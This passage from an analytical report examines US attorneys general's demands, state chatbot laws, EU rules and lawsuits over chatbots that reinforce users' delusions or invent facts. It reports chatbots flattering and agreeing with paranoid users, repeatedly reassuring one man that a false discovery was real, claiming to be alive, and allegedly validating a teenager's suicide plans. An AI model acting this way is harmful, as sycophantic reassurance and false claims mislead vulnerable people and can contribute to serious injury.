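The first two outputs need not involve a delusion. A lawyer who believes in an invented ruling is merely mistaken, and will change his mind when he looks it up.

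The claim to be alive is hard to classify because the last part of the definition can be read in two ways. It may cover all anthropomorphic output, including a character in a novelist's draft and a customer service bot that writes "I'm happy to help". Or it may cover such output only when it is false or misleading, in which case that part adds little to the rest of the definition.

Whether the true but one-sided reply counts depends on who "the user" is. If the term means the person in the conversation, the reply to the frightened man probably counts, but the same reply to the woman whose former partner really parks outside does not. A company could not tell the two cases apart by testing outputs. The test in US consumer law is more often what a reasonable consumer would think, and a reasonable consumer might see only ordinary safety advice. When a company aims a practice at a vulnerable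 group, the test can be how members of that group would see it, but OpenAI does not market ChatGPT specifically to people with paranoia.

The attorneys general also use "delusional" in its ordinary sense. They write that delusional outputs "encouraged users' delusions", applying the term first to a chatbot's text and then to a person's beliefs.

They then quote seven chatbot replies as examples of anthropomorphic output, in which the chatbot tries to prove that it exists like a living person. The first three, such as "They are killing me, it hurts", fit this description. But "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy'" is a claim about the user's sanity, and "Look at what you've built" is praise. Both are better examples of delusion reinforcement, and a filter for claims of sentience would miss them. The last three quotations seem to come from Allan Brooks's chats, but their footnotes point to the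 report on the man with bromide poisoning, apparently because of a numbering error.

### Which demands suit which problem

The letter makes 16 demands. Many of them treat "sycophantic and delusional outputs" as one category, although a measure that works for invented facts may not work for flattery.

| Demand | False statements | Flattery that strengthens a delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Train the people who rate a model's replies | Helps with facts that raters can check | Fits well, because raters tend to favour agreement |
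| Test models before release | Fits well, because test questions can have known answers | Fits, but the tests need long conversations |
| Keep a warning on the screen | Some use, because users can look things up | Probably little use |
| Recall a product if the company can't stem dangerous outputs | Hard to apply, because every current model makes some false statements | Fits well when an update made the problem worse |
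| Log incidents publicly and respond quickly | Fits errors that someone notices | Fits poorly, because the harm may take weeks to appear |
| Notify users who saw harmful outputs | Fits well, because the company can send a correction | Could help or make things worse |

The attorneys general make the demand about raters because they blame reinforcement learning from human feedback, especially thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, citing OpenAI's own explanation of its April 2025 update. This reasonably explains sycophancy but is only a small part of why models invent facts, which they also do because of pretraining and benchmarks that reward guessing. The attorneys general make 16 demands but do not ask companies to give models credit for answering "I don't know".

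OpenAI's withdrawal of the April update was in effect a recall, which works when an earlier version was better. Every earlier version of ChatGPT also confabulates, so a recall over false statements would mean withdrawing the product entirely. The letter avoids this by limiting recalls to "dangerous" outputs, but it doesn't define the word.

The warning would have to stay visible on the screen where users type. The banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did little against flattery. Warned users in the simulation do better only because they calculate how far to discount each reply. A warning could be more useful for factual errors because it can give the user a specific step, such as looking up a case before citing it.

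Notices to users raise the hardest questions. A message that a ruling doesn't exist would help the lawyer at any time before he files his brief. But the frightened man might take a message that a company had reviewed his conversations as proof that someone was watching him. Brooks, however, gave up his theory within an hour or so after another chatbot clearly contradicted it. A plain notice from OpenAI in his first week might have spared him two weeks of fear.

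The scale would also be a problem if the letter's definition applied. If a service sends a billion replies a day and one in 1,000 contains a false statement, the company would have to judge each day which of those million replies were "potentially harmful" enough to need a notice. People would soon ignore notices that arrived so often.

Some of the less technical demands are better suited to reducing flattery than invented information. The attorneys general want companies to keep safety decisions separate from revenue, and to judge executives on safety outcomes as well as growth. People enjoy flattery and come back for it, so it can be good for business. Invented court rulings have no such appeal, so companies already have a commercial reason to reduce them.

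### A defence of the broad wording

The attorneys general defined sycophancy separately and traced it to a specific stage of training, so they did not simply confuse the two problems. Their definition of delusional output also resembles the test in consumer law, which depends mainly on whether a practice is likely to mislead people and much less on how it does so. A definition limited to false statements would give companies an easy defense when a chatbot had strengthened someone's delusion with selected facts.

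The letter makes a good argument about liability. It lists four legal duties that the companies may be breaching: to warn users of risks, to avoid selling defective products, to refrain from unfair or deceptive practices, and to protect children's privacy online. The duty to avoid selling defective products covers a product that harms people without misleading them, so a state wouldn't have to settle whether each reply was false before it acted.

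The argument is weaker for the demands about testing and public reporting. A company that promised to publish its results for "sycophantic and delusional outputs" could truthfully report an improvement after fixing wrong dates. The letter could have avoided most of this problem, without changing its legal reach, by calling the second category "false or misleading output" and asking for separate results on delusion reinforcement.

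The term had already spread by the time the letter appeared. According to California Insider, 36 attorneys general had written to Congress two weeks earlier about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs that plunged people into mental illness. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a California chatbot bill, included a section headed "delusions and sycophancy". The section begins with hallucinations but clearly separates the problems. It explains that models introduce falsehoods when they hallucinate, whereas sycophancy distorts reality by reinforcing what the user already believes. The analysis discusses "chatbot psychosis" under another heading.

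### How the companies responded

The Pennsylvania Attorney General, one of the four who led the coalition, asked the companies to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026. Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, had not answered a request for comment when California Insider published its story.

The states then took formal action against OpenAI. In June 2026 a coalition of attorneys general asked the company for documents about its activities, and OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*). Florida sued the company the same month, and eight more states sued in October. At least five of the nine had signed the letter, including West Virginia, which helped lead it.

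OpenAI's reply to the October suits focused more on teenagers than on delusions. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company pointed to its protections for children, its break reminders and its work with outside experts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August. These measures address some of the letter's demands about children. Apart from the break reminders, they would have done little for Brooks, who was an adult.

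### California's SB 243

California's attorney general didn't sign the letter, but the state already had a law regulating companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026.

The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Two lawyers, Eichen and Leong (2026), write in *Adam's Law* that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as products sold as companions, because it depends on what a system can do. The definition excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, internal research or technical assistance. A law firm's in-house research tool would probably be exempt, even if it invented court rulings.

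Companies that offer companion chatbots have four main duties:

- They must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was.
- They must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must also publish the protocol.
- If they know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take steps against sexually explicit material.
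- They must warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

SB 243 therefore mostly addresses user-side harm, and only a few kinds of it. It has no rule on factual accuracy and doesn't mention delusions or sycophancy. It would not help the frightened man unless he became suicidal, nor would it help the man who replaced his salt with bromide.

The disclosure duty addresses one false belief, that the user is talking to a person. But many of the people in reports of AI psychosis knew they were talking to an AI. James, who was building a computer in his basement to free ChatGPT, would have agreed with a notice that it was artificial. He mistakenly believed it was conscious, and SB 243 doesn't stop a chatbot from claiming that it is.

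From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They must describe their protocols and say how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This number will be as hard to interpret as a count of incidents, and it could also rise just because a company made its detection system more sensitive. The law doesn't require companies to find out what happened to users after a referral.

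The law is enforced through private lawsuits, in which anyone injured by a violation can seek an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Someone whose delusion grew worse would have to show that the company had broken one of the duties above, which might be impossible even if the chatbot had clearly contributed. The law does not rule out other legal claims.

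### Adam's Law and the limits on flattery

In September 2026 California passed a second law, SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. It goes much further than SB 243 in regulating how a chatbot behaves, but mainly for users under 18 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026).

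Companies that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child, among other things:

- claiming to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human
- expressing romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using praise or flattery that is out of proportion to the context
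- discouraging the child from sharing health or safety concerns with a suitable adult

Most of these are ways of responding, and a chatbot could do several of them without saying anything false. They also resemble behaviours that Moore and colleagues measure in *DelusionEval*, so companies would not have to invent every test. The law requires companies to name the public benchmarks they consulted, and to give reasons if they used only those.

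Adam's Law also separates mechanism from outcome better than the letter does. In addition to the list above of what the chatbot may not do, it separately defines "covered harm" to the child, which includes foreseeable physical harm and severe psychological harm. A child who poisoned himself after a correct answer about chemistry could have suffered a covered harm, whether or not the reply was at fault. But the psychological harm must be foreseeable for "a reasonable child", which may exclude a child who reacted because of an unusual vulnerability to psychosis.

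The rule on flattery doesn't cover agreement, which is an important part of sycophancy. A chatbot that tells the frightened man his alarm makes sense is agreeing with him, not praising him. An earlier draft, which the Assembly committee analysed in July, would have banned "excessively sycophantic" replies. It defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires, with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement. That might have covered replies that validated Brooks's hope of a great discovery, but a fear of being watched is neither a preference nor a desire. The final version is easier to apply because nobody has to prove an effect on engagement. Neither version clearly covers a chatbot that agrees with a child's paranoid belief.

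Other rules may help with such a belief indirectly. By default, a child can chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't use earlier conversations in new ones. These limits make sense because models tend to behave worse in long conversations. But the law allows companies to store old conversations for users aged 16 or over, who can choose to continue them. A 17-year-old could presumably return to the same conversation every day, with hundreds of earlier messages still influencing the replies.

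The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of these duties begin on 1 July. The law also deletes SB 243's rules for minors and sets no later date for the deletion. Read literally, this would leave six months in which California requires neither the old three-hour reminders nor their replacements.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but emotional harm counts only if it is serious emotional distress. Large companies must have an independent audit by 2029.

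Adults may benefit by accident, because a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. A company that chose the second option could no longer let its chatbot tell adults that it was becoming conscious. Most large companies will probably prefer to check ages, since few would want to limit paying adults to two hours a day.

### Other states' chatbot laws

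MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws like California's by mid-2026, though it names only eleven. All require reminders that the chatbot is AI and a protocol for suicidal users. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the protocol to threats against other people, which would matter in a case like the Connecticut killing that the letter mentions.

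*The Rest of the West*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, finds that Oregon and Washington regulate a chatbot's behaviour more closely than SB 243 does. Both states' laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Tennessee's narrower law, in force since July 2026, bans AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws*.

| Law | False or misleading claims it addresses | Ways of responding it addresses |
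|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Seeming to be human (notice required) | Content about suicide and self-harm |
| California, Adam's Law (minors) | Being human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion | Disproportionate flattery, romantic interest, encouraging emotional reliance |
| Oregon | Seeming to be human (notice required) | Simulating emotional dependence with minors, using rewards to prolong their use |
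| Washington | Being human | Excessive praise, romantic role-play and promoting isolation with minors |
| Tennessee | Being a licensed mental health professional | None |

The false claims in the table are all about the chatbot itself. Legislators evidently chose them because they could lead a user to trust or love a machine, not because of a general concern with accuracy. This choice is defensible, since no current model could follow a rule against all false statements. But it would have left Brooks with most of his false evidence. For example, none of these laws would clearly have forbidden ChatGPT to tell him that he had cracked 1024-bit keys.

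FPF warns that terms such as "excessive praise" are undefined and could cover harmless replies. Companies that face several such laws may apply the strictest one everywhere. That could protect more people but could also make chatbots less useful to a child who has good reason to want encouragement.

### Accuracy and manipulation in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals with accuracy and manipulation in separate articles. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, and their providers must state the relevant accuracy measures in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include certain tools for hiring, credit scoring and helping judges research the law. A research tool made for judges could therefore breach Article 15 by inventing rulings, but the article would not normally cover a general chatbot that invented the same rulings for a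 lawyer.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The dates matter little to people who use an ordinary chatbot at home, because such a chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some kinds of manipulation whatever the system's risk level. One ban covers subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The technique must materially distort a person's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. This ban could cover manipulation with true statements, which a rule on accuracy would miss.

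The word "purposefully" makes the article hard to apply to the frightened man's case, because the company trained its chatbot to please people, not to make them paranoid. The article covers techniques that have a distorting effect even if that was not their objective, and a regulator could argue that a company acts purposefully once it knows about the effect and doesn't change the training. A company would reply that agreeing too readily is a defect, not a technique.

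A second ban in Article 5 avoids this problem because it doesn't contain the word "purposefully". It covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. A long-standing mental illness could count as a disability. It is less clear whether a first psychotic episode would, and most of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were having their first. "Exploit" may also imply more than failing to notice that a user is ill.

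### Serious incidents and the code for general-purpose models

The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its outcome. An incident or malfunction counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to someone's health, or certain other serious results, such as major property damage. The bromide poisoning could meet this definition without anyone having to decide whether ChatGPT's answer was false. The fine for filing invented rulings probably would not meet it. A delusion that put someone in hospital would likely qualify, but it is less clear when a delusion that never leads to treatment becomes serious harm.

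The EU AI Act requires only two groups to report serious incidents: providers of high-risk systems and providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the act describes as posing systemic risk. The second group matters most here because the popular chatbots run on its models. Providers can report only incidents they learn about, and a hospital that treats a psychotic patient may not know which chatbot the patient used or what it wrote.

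A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how these providers can meet their duties. It names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that they should always assess, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code lists a model's tendency to hallucinate separately, as a characteristic that can lead to risks rather than as one of the risks themselves.

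But the code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. An influence campaign before an election fits this description well, but a chatbot that agrees with one frightened man does not. A million such conversations might not fit either, because the users would end up with different beliefs that nobody had planned. The code does draw attention to persuasion over many conversational turns, so a provider that tests for harmful manipulation may also find some delusion reinforcement.

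### Accuracy complaints under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers some ordinary false statements that the AI Act does not. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI reportedly answered that it could block information about the person but could not correct the date.

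In March 2025, noyb filed a second, much more serious complaint. A Norwegian man had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his children. The reply also included correct details, such as his home town and the number of his children, which could have made the story more convincing to anyone who knew him.

These complaints concern model errors in the strict sense. The complainants don't have to show that anyone believed the output, whereas the attorneys general ask whether output is likely to mislead. The GDPR's usual remedy, correcting a record, suits a database better than a language model, which has no single entry for a person's birthday. A company can filter a name or let the model look up facts, but neither step guarantees that the error won't return.

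The accuracy rule covers only information about identifiable people, so it wouldn't apply to a wrong treaty date or an invented ruling with fictional parties. But it might cover some replies that reinforce delusions. ChatGPT's assurance to Brooks that he was "not even remotely crazy" is a statement about an identifiable person's mental health, and a European user who received the same answer while psychotic could argue that it was inaccurate personal data. That argument wouldn't work against the reply about doorbell cameras, whose only explicit claim about the user is that his alarm makes sense.

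## Lawsuits over false answers and over reinforced delusions

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer because the airline's chatbot had misstated a refund rule. In 2025 an American radio host lost a suit against OpenAI over a crime ChatGPT had invented. Both cases depended largely on whether someone had reasonably believed a false statement. Families who sue over deaths that followed long conversations with chatbots rely mainly on product liability law, under which a chatbot can be defective even if everything it writes is true.

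### A wrong refund rule

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the discount within a week, but Air Canada refused.

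In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's false answer as negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

The chatbot's reply was easy to prove false because it contradicted the airline's own page. The parties mostly argued about responsibility and reliance. Air Canada denied that it was liable for what its chatbot wrote, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal responded that customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.

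Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. The tribunal made two $10 errors in its calculation, both of which reduced Moffatt's award. The airline mentioned contract terms that might have protected it but never produced them, so the case doesn't settle whether a written disclaimer would have worked. Air Canada also never explained what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the error may not have come from a language model.

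The lawyer who files an invented ruling would find it much harder than Moffatt did to show reasonable reliance, because courts expect lawyers to read the cases they cite.

### An invented crime

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) reports that, after several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

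Defamation damages a person's reputation, so it depends on what other people believe. Riehl didn't believe the accusation, and within 90 minutes he knew that ChatGPT had made it up. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reports that the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, and that Walters had conceded he suffered no actual damages.

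Disclaimers mattered mainly to the first reason. Riehl had seen OpenAI's general warnings about errors, and AEI notes that ChatGPT also told him during the conversation that it could not open his link to the court document and had no information about the period in question. Walters argued in a brief, quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, that these warnings made OpenAI a high-tech version of "the neighborhood gossip", who repeats a rumour after admitting that it may be untrue.

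His objection has some merit. Goldman points out that if general disclaimers are enough, nobody can win this kind of case. But the ruling concerned a reader who had unusually good reasons to doubt the accusation. OpenAI would face a much harder case if an employer had read the same accusation about a job applicant, believed it and rejected the applicant.

Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, because it knew that ChatGPT would make things up. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful the company had been. She refused to apply that standard, called strict liability, to defamation. The families in the delusion cases rely on a form of strict liability that already exists for products.

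### When a chatbot counts as a defective product

In most US states, a company that sells a defective product can be liable for the resulting injuries even if it took reasonable care. A product has a design defect if the danger comes from how the company designed it, as with a car whose fuel tank bursts in ordinary collisions. Under California law, injured people can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of the design outweighed its benefits. The second test usually involves comparing the product with a safer design the company could have used.

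Failure to warn is a separate defect, in which the company knew or should have known about a risk and didn't give an adequate warning. Plaintiffs can also bring both claims as negligence, and then it does matter how careful the company was.

Neither claim requires a false statement. If the frightened man sued over the advice about number plates, he could accept that doorbell cameras record the street. He would allege that the company had trained its chatbot to agree with people in his condition, or had known about this tendency and not told him.

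These claims work only if a chatbot counts as a product, a main question in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that he had become obsessed with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters, and that the company had released it to children without adequate safeguards. The company argued that software doesn't count as a product because it isn't a tangible good. The court rejected the company's motion to dismiss in May 2025, as described in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

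The judge, Anne Conway, also declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Futurism quotes her as writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the product claims continue to the extent that they concerned defects in the app, not the ideas or expression in its characters' messages.

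That limit follows older cases about books. In 1991 a US appeals court ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, holding that product liability did not extend to the information in the book. A person who describes a chatbot's fault as false information may therefore have a weaker product liability claim than one who describes it as a design that encourages agreement. A chatbot's tendency to agree is hard to classify as either information or design, though, because it results from training but users encounter it only as words.

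No court will decide this in Garcia's case, because Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and several similar suits on undisclosed terms. Conway had assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as judges do when a defendant asks for an early dismissal, but nobody has proved them at trial.

### A suicide and a murder-suicide

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging in their complaint that his death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They say he first used ChatGPT for homework and then confided in it, and that over several months it discussed methods of suicide with him and validated his plans. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their claim that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200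 mentions of suicide by Adam.

These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the death. The parents' main complaint is that ChatGPT gave Adam encouragement and practical information, so a more accurate model would not have resolved it. The April 2025 update cannot explain what happened, because Adam died about two weeks before OpenAI released it.

False statements play a larger part in the lawsuits over the Connecticut killing that the attorneys general mentioned in their letter. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and the administrator of Soelberg's estate sued in a federal court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes the federal complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg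 he wasn't crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. If the quotations are accurate, ChatGPT made several false statements that a fact-checker could have corrected, but both estates are suing over design defect and failure to warn rather than over each false statement.

OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case because it overlapped with the mother's. He refused in April 2026, partly because a model might encourage delusions in a way that leads to violence against others but not to suicide, or the reverse. OpenAI might also have known about only one of these risks. The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

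| Case | Who came to harm | Main legal theory | Does the output have to be false or misleading? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | The user | Negligent misrepresentation | Yes | Customer won in February 2024 |
| Walters v. OpenAI | A person ChatGPT described | Defamation | Yes | OpenAI won in the trial court in May 2025 |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | The user | Product liability | No | Settlement agreed in January 2026 |
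| Raine v. OpenAI | The user | Product liability | No | Pending in state court |
| Adams estate v. OpenAI | The user's mother | Product liability | No | Pending in state court |
| Soelberg estate v. OpenAI | The user | Product liability | No | Allowed to proceed in federal court in April 2026 |

Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge combined about a dozen state cases so that one court could handle their shared questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) lists the Raine and Connecticut cases among them, and the order, Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also names Allan Brooks's suit. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that plaintiffs' lawyers at a July hearing expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to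 50 or more. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints against OpenAI in two days of October, eight of them filed by states. They mention no trial or ruling on whether ChatGPT is defective.

The plaintiffs may struggle to identify a defect in a system that can answer the same message differently each time. Comparisons between models could help them, because if another model endorses delusions much less often and is still useful, a safer design was probably possible. But OpenAI must have been able to build that design at the time, so a model from 2026 is weaker evidence than one from early 2025.

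Causation will probably be even harder to prove. Moffatt only had to show that an accurate answer would have prevented a last-minute purchase. Soelberg's estate has to show that he would not have killed himself without months of conversation with ChatGPT, although its own complaint describes him as "more than ready to believe" in a delusional world. His vulnerability gives OpenAI an alternative explanation for his death, but it doesn't rule out liability, because someone who injures an unusually fragile person can still be responsible for the injury.

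The remedies differ too. Money could leave Moffatt as well off as an accurate answer would have. In another case from April 2026, a woman alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until another hearing in May. Correcting his earlier chats would have done little to protect her.

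### Whether a warning about errors is a defence

ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes helped OpenAI defend itself against Walters because his claim required a reader to take the output as fact. The notice is much less relevant to a complaint that ChatGPT agreed with a user's delusion, since the frightened man could check every fact in the reply and still go back to his window.

OpenAI has still relied on its terms of use in the Raine case. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the company cited limited liability. Its terms told users not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of factual information. That would be a reasonable reply to someone who had trusted a wrong date, but Adam's parents don't claim that a factual error caused his death.

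The notice is more relevant where false statements helped a delusion grow, as they did with Brooks. OpenAI could argue that he had been told to expect errors. But ChatGPT repeated the warning in its replies to Riehl and contradicted it in its replies to Brooks. Brooks did roughly the checking that a notice about mistakes is meant to encourage. He asked more than 50 times whether his discovery was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him.

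A notice could instead describe the right risk, for instance that long conversations may strengthen mistaken beliefs. This would weaken a failure-to-warn claim, but it might not protect many people. When Ibrahim and colleagues tested a banner about sycophancy, it barely changed how users felt. Their result could even help a company in court, because a plaintiff normally has to show that a proper warning would have prevented the harm. That is difficult if people tend to ignore such warnings. A design-defect claim avoids this problem because it concerns what the company should have built.

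Some suits involve both kinds of harm. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. A notice about errors addresses the medical advice more directly than the spiritual guidance that may have made him trust it. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents whose daughter died after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. They accuse it of effectively practising medicine without a licence, an objection that would apply even if each step in the schedule had been pharmacologically sound.

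The eight states that sued in October avoid part of the difficulty by focusing on what OpenAI said about its product. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and also of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". The states must therefore show that the company's own statements were misleading. Wrong tax advice and encouragement of paranoia can both serve as evidence of this, so the states have less need to separate the two than an engineer would. A general notice about errors also looks weaker when the company's advertising promised reliability.

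### The misuse defence

In November 2025 OpenAI answered the Raine complaint. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. The company also pleaded that his own conduct had caused or contributed to the harm. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the company's description of that conduct as "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI's policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

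The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). "Programmed" is too strong, since developers don't write or choose a chatbot's individual replies. But they do choose which behavior to reward in training, and a user who receives encouraging replies has little reason to think he is misusing the product.

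The pleading's wording should be read with some caution, because defendants can lose defences they leave out and so usually list every one they might need. The figure of more than 100 referrals could matter to a jury, but it doesn't rebut the allegation by itself, because a chatbot can recommend help in one message and encourage a plan in another.

Misuse is a weak defence when a company could have foreseen it. Carmakers have to plan for drivers who speed, even though speeding is illegal. OpenAI was already testing its models with some questions about suicide by the spring of 2025, and the Raines allege that its monitoring had flagged Adam's messages. That would make it hard to call a suicidal teenager's conversations unforeseeable. OpenAI has a better argument when a user hides his intentions. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in the suit over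 the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned.

Even a partly successful defence could lower what the company owes, because California courts can reduce damages by the injured person's share of the fault. If a jury set a family's loss at $10 million and assigned 40% of the blame to the user, the company could owe $6 million.

"User-side harm" can make that kind of argument sound more natural than it is, because readers can easily take the phrase to mean harm that comes from the user, much as NIST's footnote grouped emotional entanglement with misuse. Facts that make someone vulnerable, such as loneliness or earlier suicidal thoughts, then begin to look like wrongdoing. Those facts may be evidence about causation in a lawsuit, but they are not misconduct.

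The phrase also fits the Connecticut killing badly. Suzanne Adams was not the user in those conversations, so nobody can plausibly accuse her of misusing ChatGPT or ignoring its notices. OpenAI can still blame her son, but a classification that recorded her death only as the result of his "unsafe use" would leave out whether the product was unsafe for a man in his condition, which her estate has asked the court to decide.

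Air Canada also blamed the user when its chatbot gave a false answer. It said that Moffatt should have checked another page, and lost because the tribunal thought it reasonable to trust the chatbot. Product liability law has no equally simple test for cases where a person trusted a chatbot's encouragement, and the coordinated California cases may be the first to produce one.

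## Recording cause and outcome separately, and the case against dividing them

A regulator that collects reports of harm can record what happened without deciding who is liable, as a court must. In 1994 a US Army medical clinic reported a problem that arose while staff were trying to resuscitate an infant. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, found that the channel for exhaled air was blocked after someone used a lubricant to reconnect the breathing tube. The agency then warned manufacturers, users and foreign governments.

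Other hospitals could not have learned to look for lubricant in the tube from the label "user error" or "device failure", though either would have been defensible for this event. Device regulators now use separate fields to record what the device did, what investigators found and what happened to the patient. The same method would suit most chatbot cases, although according to one philosophical argument, a person and a chatbot can form a delusion together.

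### How device regulators code an event

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, publishes a shared set of codes for harmful events. IMDRF (2020) divides the codes into seven groups and expects each report to include codes from all of them. FDA code lists follow the same groups. In the EU, the codes became mandatory in manufacturers' incident reports during 2020, according to MedTech Europe (2020).

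In a teaching example from an IMDRF coding guide (2026), AI software that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia misses a case in a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who gets treatment late and ends up in intensive care. The software's training data contained too few elderly patients with other illnesses. The problem appeared only after an update meant to improve detection of other conditions.

| Code group | Question | Codes in the X-ray example |
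|---|---|---|
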